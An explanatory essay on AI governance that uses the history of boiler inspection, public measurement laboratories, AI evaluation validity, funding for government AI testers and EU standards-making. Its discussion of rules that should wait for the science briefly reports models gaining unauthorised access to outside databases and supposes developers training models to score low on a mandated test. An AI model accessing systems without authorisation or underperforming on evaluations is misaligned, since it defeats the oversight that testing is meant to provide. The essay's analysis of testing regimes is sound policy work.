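# Third-party testing and technical standards as a way to govern AI safety

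## How a testing regime works, shown by the steam boiler

Third-party testing is testing of a product or organisation by a body that is neither its maker nor its buyer. It normally relies on a standard, a written specification of what a product, process or organisation must do and often of how to measure it. Boilers, aircraft, medical implants and cars all became subject to some mixture of third-party testing and standards, and in late 2026 governments are arguing over whether frontier AI (general-purpose AI systems at or near the best current performance) should too. Developers still run most of the evaluations of their own models. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A few public institutes and non-profit groups also test some models, and laws on outside audits are new or still in draft. A call for independent testing leaves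 most of the design undecided, including who pays the tester, what counts as passing, who checks the tester's work, and what a company that fails must stop doing.

Steam boilers can help answer these questions, partly because the United States got several of the answers wrong and then tried again. Its steamboat act of 1838 was the first federal safety regulation, and the last main part of the boiler regime was not in place until 1919.

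### Finding out why boilers burst

In the 1830s, a steamboat on the Mississippi or the Ohio had a row of cylindrical iron boilers, each with a fire at one end and flues that carried hot gas through the water inside. The first deadly explosion came in 1816, aboard the *Washington*. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on western waters and 45 in the rest of the country, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in the magazine Invention & Technology.

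Passengers had little but the owner's word that a boiler was sound. This resembled what is now called self-certification, in which the maker declares on its own responsibility that its product meets the standard, although the rivers had no common standard to meet. A committee of the U.S. Congress later recorded the argument for relying on owners' self-interest, which was that an explosion ruined the owner too and that the crew's own lives were at stake. The committee first replied that steamboat owners were generally groups of people who ran the business through agents. This was a fair point, since in 1840 fewer than a fifth of western steamboats had a single owner and almost a third had five or more. The typical owner therefore bore only a fraction of the loss and was not on board when the boiler exploded.

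Philadelphia's city council had looked into boiler explosions as early as 1817. Its panel recommended two safety valves on each boiler, one of them locked against tampering, and a pressure test like the one gunmakers used on barrels. The state legislature ignored the advice, though both ideas appeared in federal law 35 years later. But the panel had not worked out why boilers exploded, and until someone did, any proposed rule was one opinion among many.

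In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to report on the causes. Ingham's investigators learned very little from the industry, whose members told them that explosions were none of the government's business. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a customs surveyor who tried repeatedly to visit a steamboat in New York harbour and always found the captain absent or indisposed. Then Ingham read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, had opened its own inquiry but had no money for experiments. He offered to pay for them, and Alexander Dallas Bache, the scientist who supervised the work, estimated that it would cost about $1,500. This was the first time the federal government had paid for private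 research.

The Institute's members had argued that the work should go to a body whose reputation placed its "motives beyond suspicion". They built a small glass boiler, so that they could watch the water, and a larger iron one in a brick furnace, and used them to test popular theories of why boilers burst. When they let water into an overheated boiler, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added. This contradicted a reputable engineer's claim that the water would flash into steam violently enough to burst the boiler. They also ruled out the idea that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. In an abandoned quarry, the team burst boilers by raising the steam pressure gradually, which rivermen had believed was impossible without a sudden jump in pressure. A second group under the chemist Walter Johnson built machines to measure how heat changed the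 strength of iron, steel and copper.

The explanation that came out of this was much more ordinary than the theories. Hot metal with no water against it weakens and gives way at pressures it used to bear. This also fits the odd fact that most of the explosions happened at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat stopped for passengers, while the crew kept the fire going so they could leave quickly.

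The Institute reported in 1836 and 1837, recommending inspection and certification, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. But the separate printing of the boiler report had only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849, more than a decade later, the Commissioner of Patents issued long abstracts of the study in an edition of 10,000.

### The act of 1838 and the act of 1852

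Congress did not act on the recommendations until after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people by one count and more than 180 by another. That July it passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required owners to get a certificate every six months that their boilers were "sound and fit for use". The inspectors were third parties, appointed by federal district judges, who swore an oath of impartiality and could have no interest in the manufacture of engines or boilers.

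The act lacked most of the other parts of a testing regime. Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets a standard, but Congress had set no standard for pressure, plate thickness or testing. The inspector looked the boiler over and gave an opinion. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, consider even a thorough visual inspection essentially useless without a pressure test. The inspector also depended on owners for all his income from the job, since they called him in and paid him $5 for each boiler inspection. That comes close to what people now call auditee-pays, in which the company under examination chooses and pays its examiner. An inspector who refused certificates could expect fewer calls, and the act did not stop an owner from trying another inspector after one had refused. Langlois and colleagues describe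 the inspections as often perfunctory when they were not fraudulent.

The penalties looked severe, but all except the licence penalty applied only after an explosion, which the regime was meant to prevent. Running without a licence carried a $500 penalty, half of which went to the informer. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. In a civil suit, the explosion itself counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few people ever sued, in part because many owners had nothing worth suing for.

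In August 1852 the U.S. Congress tried again, this time with a numerical standard. The reference boiler was 42 inches across, made of good wrought-iron plate at least a quarter of an inch thick, and its maximum working pressure was 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors rated every other high-pressure boiler by comparing its strength with that of the reference boiler. For a thin cylinder, the stress in the metal is the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the thickness, which for the reference boiler comes to 9,240 pounds per square inch. A 48-inch boiler of the same plate reaches that stress at a steam pressure of about 96 pounds per square inch, so that would be its rating. Makers had to stamp each plate with their name and the quality of the iron.

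Conformity assessment means any procedure that shows whether something meets a standard, and the 1852 system used three kinds: testing, inspection and an early form of audit. For the test, inspectors filled the boiler with water once a year and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure, or 165 pounds for a boiler rated at 110. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that failed would split or leak rather than explode as it could under steam. The Treasury issued instruments of uniform construction so that pressure readings in Pittsburgh and New Orleans would be comparable. Inspectors also examined the valves, gauges, pipes and pumps, and had to board boats between annual visits often enough to catch neglect. Finally, crews had to answer reasonable questions about their machinery and how they managed it. A full audit checks a company's claims, systems and practices against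 stated criteria, using information that is not public.

Under the act, shipowners kept paying for inspection, although Langlois and colleagues write that the government took over the cost. Owners paid the customs collector between $20 and $35 a year, according to tonnage, and the Treasury paid inspectors fixed salaries of $200 to $2,000, depending on the district. An inspector who took any other fee lost the office and could go to prison for six months. The industry still funded the system, but an inspector's income no longer depended on a particular owner's goodwill.

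The President also appointed nine supervising inspectors, chosen for their knowledge of steam, who examined the work of the local boards and could go aboard boats that a board had already passed. This was an early form of back-check, a repeat measurement by a second body to see whether the first tester reported truthfully. If a local board had neglected its duty, the supervisor reported it to the Treasury Secretary, who could dismiss the people responsible.

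Failing an inspection now had consequences before anyone was hurt. A passenger steamer could not get its papers without a certificate, and sailing anyway brought the same penalties as sailing without a licence. Inspectors had to give their reasons for a refusal in writing, and the owner could appeal to the supervising inspector. No other board could inspect the boat until the owner had fixed the faults, so owners could not look for a more lenient inspector. Congress still left some large gaps. Ferries, tugs and towboats remained under the weak rules of 1838 until 1871.

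### What happened on the rivers

The historian John G. Burke gave the standard account of these events in his 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power". As Langlois and colleagues summarise it, an unregulated system failed, deaths mounted (some 3,270 between 1816 and 1848, by one estimate), and public outcry and scientific advice pushed Congress to regulate well. Langlois and colleagues doubted that the unregulated system had failed. Total deaths are a poor measure of safety when traffic is growing, and person-miles on the western rivers rose from about 50 million in 1825 to almost 2.8 billion in 1860, so they used rates instead. The table averages their yearly figures over four periods.

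| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 5.4 | 39 |
| 1831–1838 | 2.0 | 21 |
| 1839–1852, under the first act | 0.93 | 8.8 |
| 1853–1860, under the second act | 0.23 | 2.8 |

The 1838 act probably did not cause the halving of the explosion rate between the second and third rows. The rate had been falling since the 1820s. When Langlois and colleagues fitted a trend to the whole period and tested whether either law shifted it, the 1852 act showed a statistically significant effect but the 1838 act never did. In their main model, the explosion rate after 1852 is about 65 per cent lower than the trend and the other variables would predict. Projecting the earlier pattern forward gives a similar result for the first years, with 0.95 explosions per 100 million person-miles expected in 1853 and 0.22 observed. By 1860 the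 expected rate had fallen to 0.37, against an actual rate of 0.22, so the law partly brought forward improvements that would have come later anyway.

It is hard to tell from 36 yearly figures how much of the drop the law caused, because several other things changed at about the same time. Just before 1852, many boats acquired the "doctor pump", a separate pump that kept feeding the boilers while the boat was stopped. Glass water gauges became practical around 1850, and wrought iron replaced cast iron in boiler heads. Single owners, who had more reason to supervise their crews, became more common. Langlois and colleagues checked for such effects by treating the law as if it had passed in 1848 or 1850, and found no significant shift at either date, which is somewhat reassuring. But the law and the technology were not really separate. Congress required an ample supply of water to the boilers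 at all times, "whether such vessel is in motion or not", which came close to ordering a doctor pump for every boat that lacked one. A standard can do a good deal just by making the worst operators do what the better ones already do.

Langlois and colleagues also suggest that federal research may have mattered more than federal regulation. That could be right, but their statistical model doesn't measure research, and the Institute's small print run is some evidence against it.

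Contemporaries were less impressed by the new system than the figures would suggest. In 1853 Scientific American, in *Steamboat Accidents*, complained that accidents had not ceased and repeated its view that everything depended on the ability and honesty of the inspectors. An engineer's letter in the same magazine, *The New Steamboat Law*, alleged that a new administration had already replaced good supervising inspectors with men who could not have stopped a steamer's engines. The Treasury also made a technical mistake. The 1852 act called for alloy plugs that melted when a boiler overheated, an idea the Franklin Institute had studied. Officials adopted the Evans safety guard, a patented device built around such an alloy, and by 1855 it was on hundreds of steamboats. Bernhardt concludes that it apparently did not work well. Working engineers called it a humbug, and their resistance ended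 its use by the early 1860s.

Other dangers changed little. According to a count in Scientific American, 487 people died in steamer accidents in 1860, 308 of them in collisions.

### Inspection joined to insurance

None of this applied to boilers on land, in mills and factories, where the inspectors were private for decades. In Britain, coroners investigating boiler deaths regularly called an independent engineer, very often William Fairbairn of Manchester. A life of Fairbairn reproduced by Electric Scotland describes an inquest at Bolton after an explosion that killed fourteen people. Fairbairn pointed out the defects, and the jury returned a verdict of manslaughter against one of the firm's partners. In 1854–55 boiler owners and engineers in Manchester set up an association to find defects before boilers exploded. Its inspectors examined the boilers of members, who paid a subscription.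 Membership was voluntary, so careless owners could stay out.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, gave the inspector a financial stake in the result. According to Design World, it opened a year after the steamboat *Sultana* exploded, and it required inspections as part of its insurance. The company's own engineers did the inspecting. Boiler owners still paid the inspector, as they had in 1838, now through their premiums, but if the engineers passed a bad boiler, the company paid for the damage. An owner whose boiler failed inspection could lose coverage, but not the right to run the boiler.

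An insurer with thousands of boilers on its books also has good reason to set standards for how they are built. Hartford wrote construction standards in 1888, and the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them a year later under its own name. By then the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body founded in 1880, had published a code for conducting boiler trials. All of this was voluntary, and boilers kept exploding. One count gives 159 explosions in the United States in 1880, and Hartford's figures show 365 in 1897. The number of boilers was also growing quickly, so the rise does not prove that inspection was failing, but the explosions show that private inspection had left many boilers dangerous.

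### From one factory to a national code

On 20 March 1905 the boiler of the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. The firm kept the old boiler as a backup, and the chief engineer, who was among the dead, had not trusted it. But a representative of the firm testified that an inspection the previous December had found it in apparently good condition, and a manager at Hartford said that nobody could have discovered the defect.

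He may well have been right. The makers had joined the plates with a lap seam, one edge laid over the other and riveted, and a crack had grown there out of sight. Bowditch, a curator of industry at the Henry Ford Museum, describes such faults as true stress cracks that develop slowly, which is why the later ASME code barred lap-seam boilers more than twenty years old from high-pressure service. That limit alone would not have retired the Grover boiler, which dated from 1890. Hartford had a strong financial reason to find the crack, but inspectors had no means of seeing inside the joint. The district attorney brought no charges and a judge held the Grover company blameless, but the disaster bankrupted it. Thousands of similar boilers were in use across the country.

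A second shoe factory boiler exploded in nearby Lynn in December 1906, and a new governor demanded action. Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules, whose first draft filled three pages. Manufacturers objected to "needless government interference", but ASME helped persuade them, and in 1907 the state passed an act on the operation and inspection of boilers. Rules that an insurer had set as terms of business were now law, and state inspectors set the pressure at which owners could run their boilers.

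Three years later, a boiler inspected under this system killed 17 people. The Morewood Lake Ice Company in Pittsfield owned a second-hand locomotive boiler, which it used for two or three weeks a year during the ice harvest. In the spring of 1910, a state inspector required changes and then permitted it to run at 70 pounds per square inch. On 29 December, the first morning of the season, the safety valve began blowing off when the gauge showed only 35 to 40 pounds, although the valve was set to open at 80. The engineer concluded that the valve was faulty and removed its cap. But the gauge was reading low because rust had clogged its fittings, so the needle stayed in the safe range while the pressure rose beyond what the boiler could withstand.

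The inspector may have done everything properly in the spring, but the certificate only covered the boiler's condition that day. By December, the boiler had a blocked gauge, a valve set ten pounds above the permitted pressure, and an operator who relied on the wrong instrument. Massachusetts tightened its rules again. Tighter rules could require better valves and more frequent inspections, but an inspection still could not ensure that a boiler stayed safe until the next one.

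Meanwhile other states and cities were writing boiler laws, and a maker who sold across state lines had to satisfy each of them. ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write one set of rules, which it published in 1915. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* lists the members as a chairman, two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer, two professors and a mechanical engineer. Volunteers still write the code, and ASME picks them for their expertise. The code is a private document and binds nobody until a legislature or regulator adopts it.

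Even with a common code, states still examined and appointed their own inspectors, and each wanted its own stamp on boilers. C. E. Gorton, who chaired a society campaigning for uniform boiler laws, described seeing a boiler with 22 stamps. In December 1919, Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to achieve what Myers called "one code, one inspector, and one stamp".

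According to the National Board's *Our First 100 Years*, the founders' main concern was a uniform set of qualifications and examinations for inspectors in every state. This gave the regime something close to accreditation, in which a body above the tester formally finds that the tester is competent and impartial. If Ohio trusted the examination that an inspector in another state had passed, it did not need to reinspect a boiler that inspector had already checked. To register each boiler, makers paid from 25 cents for the smallest to three dollars for the largest. By 1924 the Board had 338 commissioned inspectors and 75 authorised manufacturers, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp.

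Land boilers have no data series like the one for steamboats, so the effect of the Massachusetts rules and the ASME code is much harder to estimate. Steel had replaced wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900, and makers had begun to join plates edge to edge, which removed the overlap where the Grover crack grew. Both changes would have reduced explosions under any law. The code was, however, able to absorb new methods. In the 1930s, about a quarter of a century after the Brockton explosion, manufacturers began to weld drums instead of riveting them, inspectors began to use X-rays to see inside the welded joints, and the first welded drum received certification under the code.

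### The chain of steps

A regime for another technology, AI included, has to settle the same eight matters:

1. Measurement: find out how the product fails, and how to detect that before it happens.
2. Standard: write down what the product must do and how to measure it.
3. Tester: decide who examines it.
4. Payment: fund the examiner so that an honest bad result costs the examiner nothing.
5. Accreditation: have a body above the testers confirm that they are competent and impartial, and check their work.
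6. Test: examine the product itself, with enough access to find its faults.
7. Consequence: fix in advance what follows from failing.
8. Upkeep: test again as the product ages or changes, and revise the standard as knowledge improves.

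## Funding the science that tests rest on

A safety test is useful only if its result predicts harm. The water-pressure test in the act of 1852 helped inspectors judge whether a boiler would burst because, as the Franklin Institute had shown, the cause was pressure on weakened metal. If the cause had been explosive gas, the same test would have passed boilers that were about to explode.

Manufacturers tend to pay for less of this knowledge than the public needs. A finding about why a product fails helps every maker, including rivals who paid nothing for it, and may be used against the firm that did pay. If a company's product fails a test the company invented, regulators and anyone who sues can use the result as evidence, while a competitor that never looked can truthfully say it knows of no problem. Private firms still fund some of this research. Hartford wrote its boiler standards at its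 own expense because it paid for the damage no matter who had built the boiler, and AI developers employ many evaluation researchers. But a firm has little reason to publish what its researchers find, or to study questions whose answers can only hurt it.

### Two public laboratories

Congress created the National Bureau of Standards in March 1901 and allowed up to $250,000 for a laboratory. Until then, American instrument makers had often sent their devices to Germany for calibration. When fire destroyed central Baltimore in 1904, fire engines came from other cities, but their hoses would not fit the hydrants. The Bureau later collected more than 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling from around the country, and the National Fire Protection Association adopted a national standard in 1905. The Bureau also tested light bulbs for the federal government, rejected about three-quarters of an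 early shipment, and published a standard specification in 1907.

The Bureau's railway work was closer to the boiler problem. Broken rails, wheels, flanges and axles caused more than 41,000 derailments between 1902 and 1912. The Bureau studied how the steel failed, and the steel industry tightened its standards. By 1930 the rate of accidents from these causes had fallen by about two-thirds. Steelmaking was improving anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the Bureau.

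The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) started in 1915 as a clause in a naval spending bill, with twelve unpaid members and $5,000 a year. It had about 100 employees in 1922 and 426 in 1938. In 1933 it published measurements of 78 related wing sections, which its engineers had tested in a tunnel of compressed air so that small models would behave more like full-sized wings. Each section had a four-digit number that described its shape. In section 2412, the curve of the wing rises to 2 per cent of the wing's width, the highest point of the curve is 40 per cent of the way back, and the wing's thickness is 12 per cent of its width. Designers could look up a section's lift and drag without building a tunnel. Light aircraft still use some of these shapes.

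The committee's later work on handling is more relevant to AI, since it began with a quality that nobody knew how to measure. Pilots agreed that some aircraft flew well and others badly, but manufacturers had no measurable requirements to design to. NACA engineers fitted aircraft with instruments that recorded the pilot's control movements and the aircraft's response, flew more than a dozen types through set manoeuvres, and compared the recordings with the pilots' opinions. Those opinions had little to do with the damping of a long, slow rise and fall in flight, which theorists had studied closely, but depended a good deal on how hard the pilot had to pull the stick for each extra g of acceleration. Robert Gilruth, who led the later tests, turned such findings into a list of numerical requirements in 1941, and the US Army and Navy drew on it for their wartime specifications.

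### What an AI score leaves open

AI evaluation has plenty of numbers, but very little of the research that NACA used to work out which numbers mattered. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, is fairly good by the standards of the field. It has 322 questions with images, mostly about troubleshooting virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 per cent on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. The test is motivated by the fear that a model with this knowledge could help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

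Whether the score supports that fear depends first on construct validity, meaning whether the test measures what its makers claim. They wanted to capture the practical knowledge people pick up at the bench, so they looked for questions that a web search would not easily answer. But whoever writes a question has already picked out the relevant symptom and described it in the right vocabulary, while a beginner in a laboratory may not notice that anything is wrong. The test may mainly measure how well a model answers experts' questions, which is different from how well it can help someone who doesn't know what to ask.

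Results should also be reproducible, meaning that a second laboratory should get the same score from the same model. It may not if it words the instructions differently, gives the model longer to reason, or counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Outsiders can't easily check this because the test makers share the questions only with selected organisations. They have good reason to limit access, since publication would spread hazardous knowledge and the questions could end up in training data, after which a high score might only reflect memory.

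Developers and governments also have not agreed on a threshold score at which a developer must act. The test does not show that danger begins at the experts' score of 22 per cent, though that score is a natural comparison.

The link between a test score and real harm is the hardest thing to establish. Active Site, a research non-profit, tried to establish it with a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of laboratory tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In growing cells, 69 per cent of the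 AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

So models from a generation that outscored virologists on a written test made little measurable difference to volunteers' work in the laboratory. This is not very reassuring, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and models have improved enormously since. But it shows how little anyone can infer from the test score alone. The trial needed a laboratory and eight weeks of the volunteers' time, whereas running 322 questions is quick and cheap, which probably explains much of why the field has many question sets and few trials.

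Auditors would face the same problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask auditors to protect both construct validity and ecological validity, the degree to which test conditions resemble real use. They sort audits into four levels by how much confidence each gives, and consider the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund the research that would make those two levels feasible.

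### What governments spend on it

In the United States this work falls mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988). By the end of September 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had six teams, none of which was hiring. One of them studies the tests themselves, and its work includes assessing benchmarks for construct, predictive and statistical validity, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

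According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's total for 2026 nearer to $15 million because it counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI, a government body that tests frontier AI, has a reported budget of £66 million a year. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives it roughly 100 employees. Transformer estimated that this was more than three times CAISI's staff, which would put CAISI at about thirty people.

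The European Union is harder to compare. Its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only one unit specialises in safety, and the office also handles research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the EU's AI law. The clearest sign of its spending on evaluation is a 2025 tender, worth about €9 million over several years, for outside help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models.

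The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. At the rate of that total spending, UK AISI's annual budget would last four to five days and CAISI's $10 million about half a day. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since measuring a model costs far less than building one, and developers don't usually publish what they spend on evaluation. But NACA had wind tunnels that few manufacturers could match, while government AI testers could not afford to build the systems they examine. They also compete for staff with the companies that build those systems.

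A bigger budget would not ensure that results are published. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The Franklin Institute's boiler report had little effect while only 500 copies existed. Measurement science that stays inside the government has a similar problem, because other laboratories cannot repeat the work or find its mistakes.

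### Anthropic's proposals and what followed

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was early to call for more public funding for AI measurement. In *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), the company called the ability to measure AI systems "both an enabler and a prerequisite to effective regulation" and complained that funding for NIST's AI programmes had stagnated. In an accompanying memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), it asked Congress for $15 million more than in fiscal year 2023 and 22 more posts, which would have doubled NIST's AI staff. By Anthropic's count, Congress had last met NIST's request for AI posts in full in the 2020 budget, which funded 12 new positions.

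Part of the money would have paid for checking existing evaluations, including how much technical choices in running a test affect its result. NIST would also have built a voluntary testbed for language models, based on its Face Recognition Vendor Test, in which companies submit their algorithms and NIST measures the error rates.

A year later, Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) went further. The company considered its own testing insufficient because that testing relied on decisions by a single private company, and it expected the law eventually to require some third-party testing before wide deployment. It wanted governments to fund the bodies that would oversee the tests, and a trial period in which developers practised them. It also proposed testing in two stages. A fast automated screen would be designed to accept false alarms rather than miss dangers,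 and experts would then examine more thoroughly whatever it flagged.

Anthropic stood to benefit, since public research would spare developers some of the cost of proving their products safe, and trusted tests would help sell them. The company acknowledged that it was "not an impartial actor" on openly released models, which compete with its own. But the basic argument about measurement doesn't depend on who makes it, and public funding probably gives developers less influence over the tests than developer funding would.

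Congress eventually provided roughly the sum Anthropic had asked for. NIST's 2024 budget request included just under $40 million for AI, according to AI Business' *Google-backed Anthropic Calls for More Public Funding for AI Standards*. That figure included a $5 million increase, so Anthropic's target was about $50 million in total. NIST requested $47.7 million for 2025, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its *Policy Recommendations*, urged Congress to fund the request in full. For 2026, Congress enacted $56.0 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The legislators' instructions, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI work but a maximum of $10 million for CAISI.

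The administration's request for 2027 would raise NIST's AI funding to $73 million and CAISI's to $27 million, with 34 new AI posts. But it would cut NIST's total funding by more than half, from $1,847 million to $854 million. About two-thirds of that cut comes from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had added, so it would damage the laboratories less than its size suggests. Still, funding for biotechnology measurement would fall by a third, to $38 million, although biological weapons are among evaluators' main worries. AI tests draw on older sciences, so cutting those sciences can weaken the tests even while AI funding grows.

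Congress may also establish CAISI in law. The House Science Committee approved a bill to do so in June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. According to Transformer, the bill would authorise $20 million for the centre, the most that House rules then allowed, while a separate draft would authorise $100 million. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

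### Whether rules should wait for the science

Anthropic wanted work on a testing regime to start immediately because the regime would take a long time to build. But it warned that regulations are hard to remove once passed, and that a test which is easy to run but does not measure safety might achieve nothing.

The second worry is realistic, since the Evans safety guard stayed on steamboats for years although it apparently did not work. A poor AI test could do more harm. If the law required a low score on a virology quiz before release, developers would have reason to train models to do badly on the quiz, and a low score would then be even less informative than it is now.

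Waiting has drawbacks too. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may entrench ineffective policies and delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. They point out that some of the risks are no longer hypothetical, since models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Good science also does not produce rules by itself. The Franklin Institute had explained boiler explosions by 1837, but Congress took another fifteen years to pass an act with a numerical standard. A developer that dislikes regulation can also keep saying that the science isn't ready, which will always be true of some part of it.

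Federal law required certificates of airworthiness from 1926, fifteen years before Gilruth's list. In the meantime officials checked what they could, chiefly the strength of the structure, and left handling largely to the judgement of pilots. Because the certification system already existed, it could absorb numerical requirements for handling when they came later.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, similarly lets frontier developers design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it, so that lawmakers can base later rules on it. Anthropic's *Charting a Path to AI Accountability* had also proposed that the law require external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses, before release, but only after good options for it existed.

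It seems better to treat disclosure duties and pass marks separately. Duties to disclose methods, admit outside testers and report incidents are useful even if today's tests are poor, and they help to improve the tests. A pass mark should wait until someone has shown how test scores relate to harm, as NACA showed how stick forces related to pilots' opinions. Disclosure alone will not establish that relationship. It will also take trials like Active Site's, with larger groups and newer models, and no government has yet budgeted enough for them.

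## Writing the standard and giving it force

A regulator can make little use of a laboratory's measurement until someone turns it into instructions that other laboratories and companies can follow. Private bodies write most of these standards by consensus, which in this field means general agreement with no sustained opposition from any important interest, though not necessarily a unanimous vote. One such body is ASME, the engineers' society behind the American boiler code. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works worldwide. In Europe, two linked organisations, CEN and CENELEC, do most of the work on AI, and their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries.

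### From proposal to revision

The process starts with a proposal, which at ISO usually comes from a national standards body. The other members of the relevant committee vote on whether to take up the work, and a minimum number of them must promise to send experts. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also request a European standard. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which was then still a bill.

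CEN and CENELEC already had an AI committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. National bodies appoint its experts, who divide into working groups and argue over successive drafts until most of them can accept the text. Drafting is often the slowest part. The project on AI risk management began in April 2024 and had a draft ready for outsiders in June 2026, according to *AI Risk Management*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

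The draft then goes out for public comment, a stage CEN and CENELEC call the enquiry. The enquiry for EN 18286, a standard on quality management, ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. National bodies had those twelve weeks to vote and comment, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Seventeen partner organisations, including trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies, could also comment. Any stakeholder in a member country can take part without joining the national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). But buying a draft can be expensive. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German and English draft from €173.40.

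The committee then works through the comments and normally puts a revised text to a final ballot. At ISO, a draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, and the committee can confirm, revise or withdraw it.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened this procedure for AI. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and if the vote at the enquiry stage was positive, there would be no final ballot. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the change as exceptional and temporary. Without the final ballot, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry only in the standard's next version, so companies may rely on a faulty text for years after a critic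 has found the fault.

### Who sits on the committee and who pays

Standards bodies generally do not pay the experts who write for them. Employers cover their salaries and travel, so a company whose products are at stake can easily justify an engineer's time, while a charity has to find the money elsewhere. The EU tries to correct for this with grants. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission gave yearly averages of €1.37 million for consumer representatives, €1.65 million for small businesses, €833,000 for environmental groups and €366,000 for trade unions. The total is about €4.2 million a year for all European standards work, of which AI is a small part.

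That reply answered a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, that a few large technology companies dominate JTC 21. The Commission cited the committee's own questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can hardly check either claim, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. Even an accurate headcount would not measure influence, since an expert paid to spend two days a week drafting will shape more of the text than one who joins the occasional call.

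In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. That seems right but incomplete. The Commission is also right that writing the standards requires people who know how companies build AI systems. Boiler makers sat on ASME's first code committee, and that probably improved the code.

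### Design, performance and management

A design standard prescribes how to build the product, as the steamboat act of 1852 did when it required quarter-inch iron plate. An inspector can check the plate's thickness with a ruler, but a design standard may shut out a better design that its writers never thought of. In AI, the nearest equivalent is a logging requirement. The AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that they record events automatically. The Act's high-risk category includes systems used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. JTC 21 is drafting a standard with the detailed logging requirements.

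A performance standard specifies a required result and lets the developer choose the method. For example, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, requires fingerprint and face readers to accept the wrong person less than once in 10,000 attempts. That error rate almost directly measures the harm, which is letting the wrong person in. Frontier AI still has no comparable measure for biological or cyber risk.

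Management standards, the last kind, cover who is responsible for an organisation's work, what records it keeps and how it deals with faults. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published in December 2023. Companies can get certified against it. Another is EN 18286, which covers governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life cycle, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

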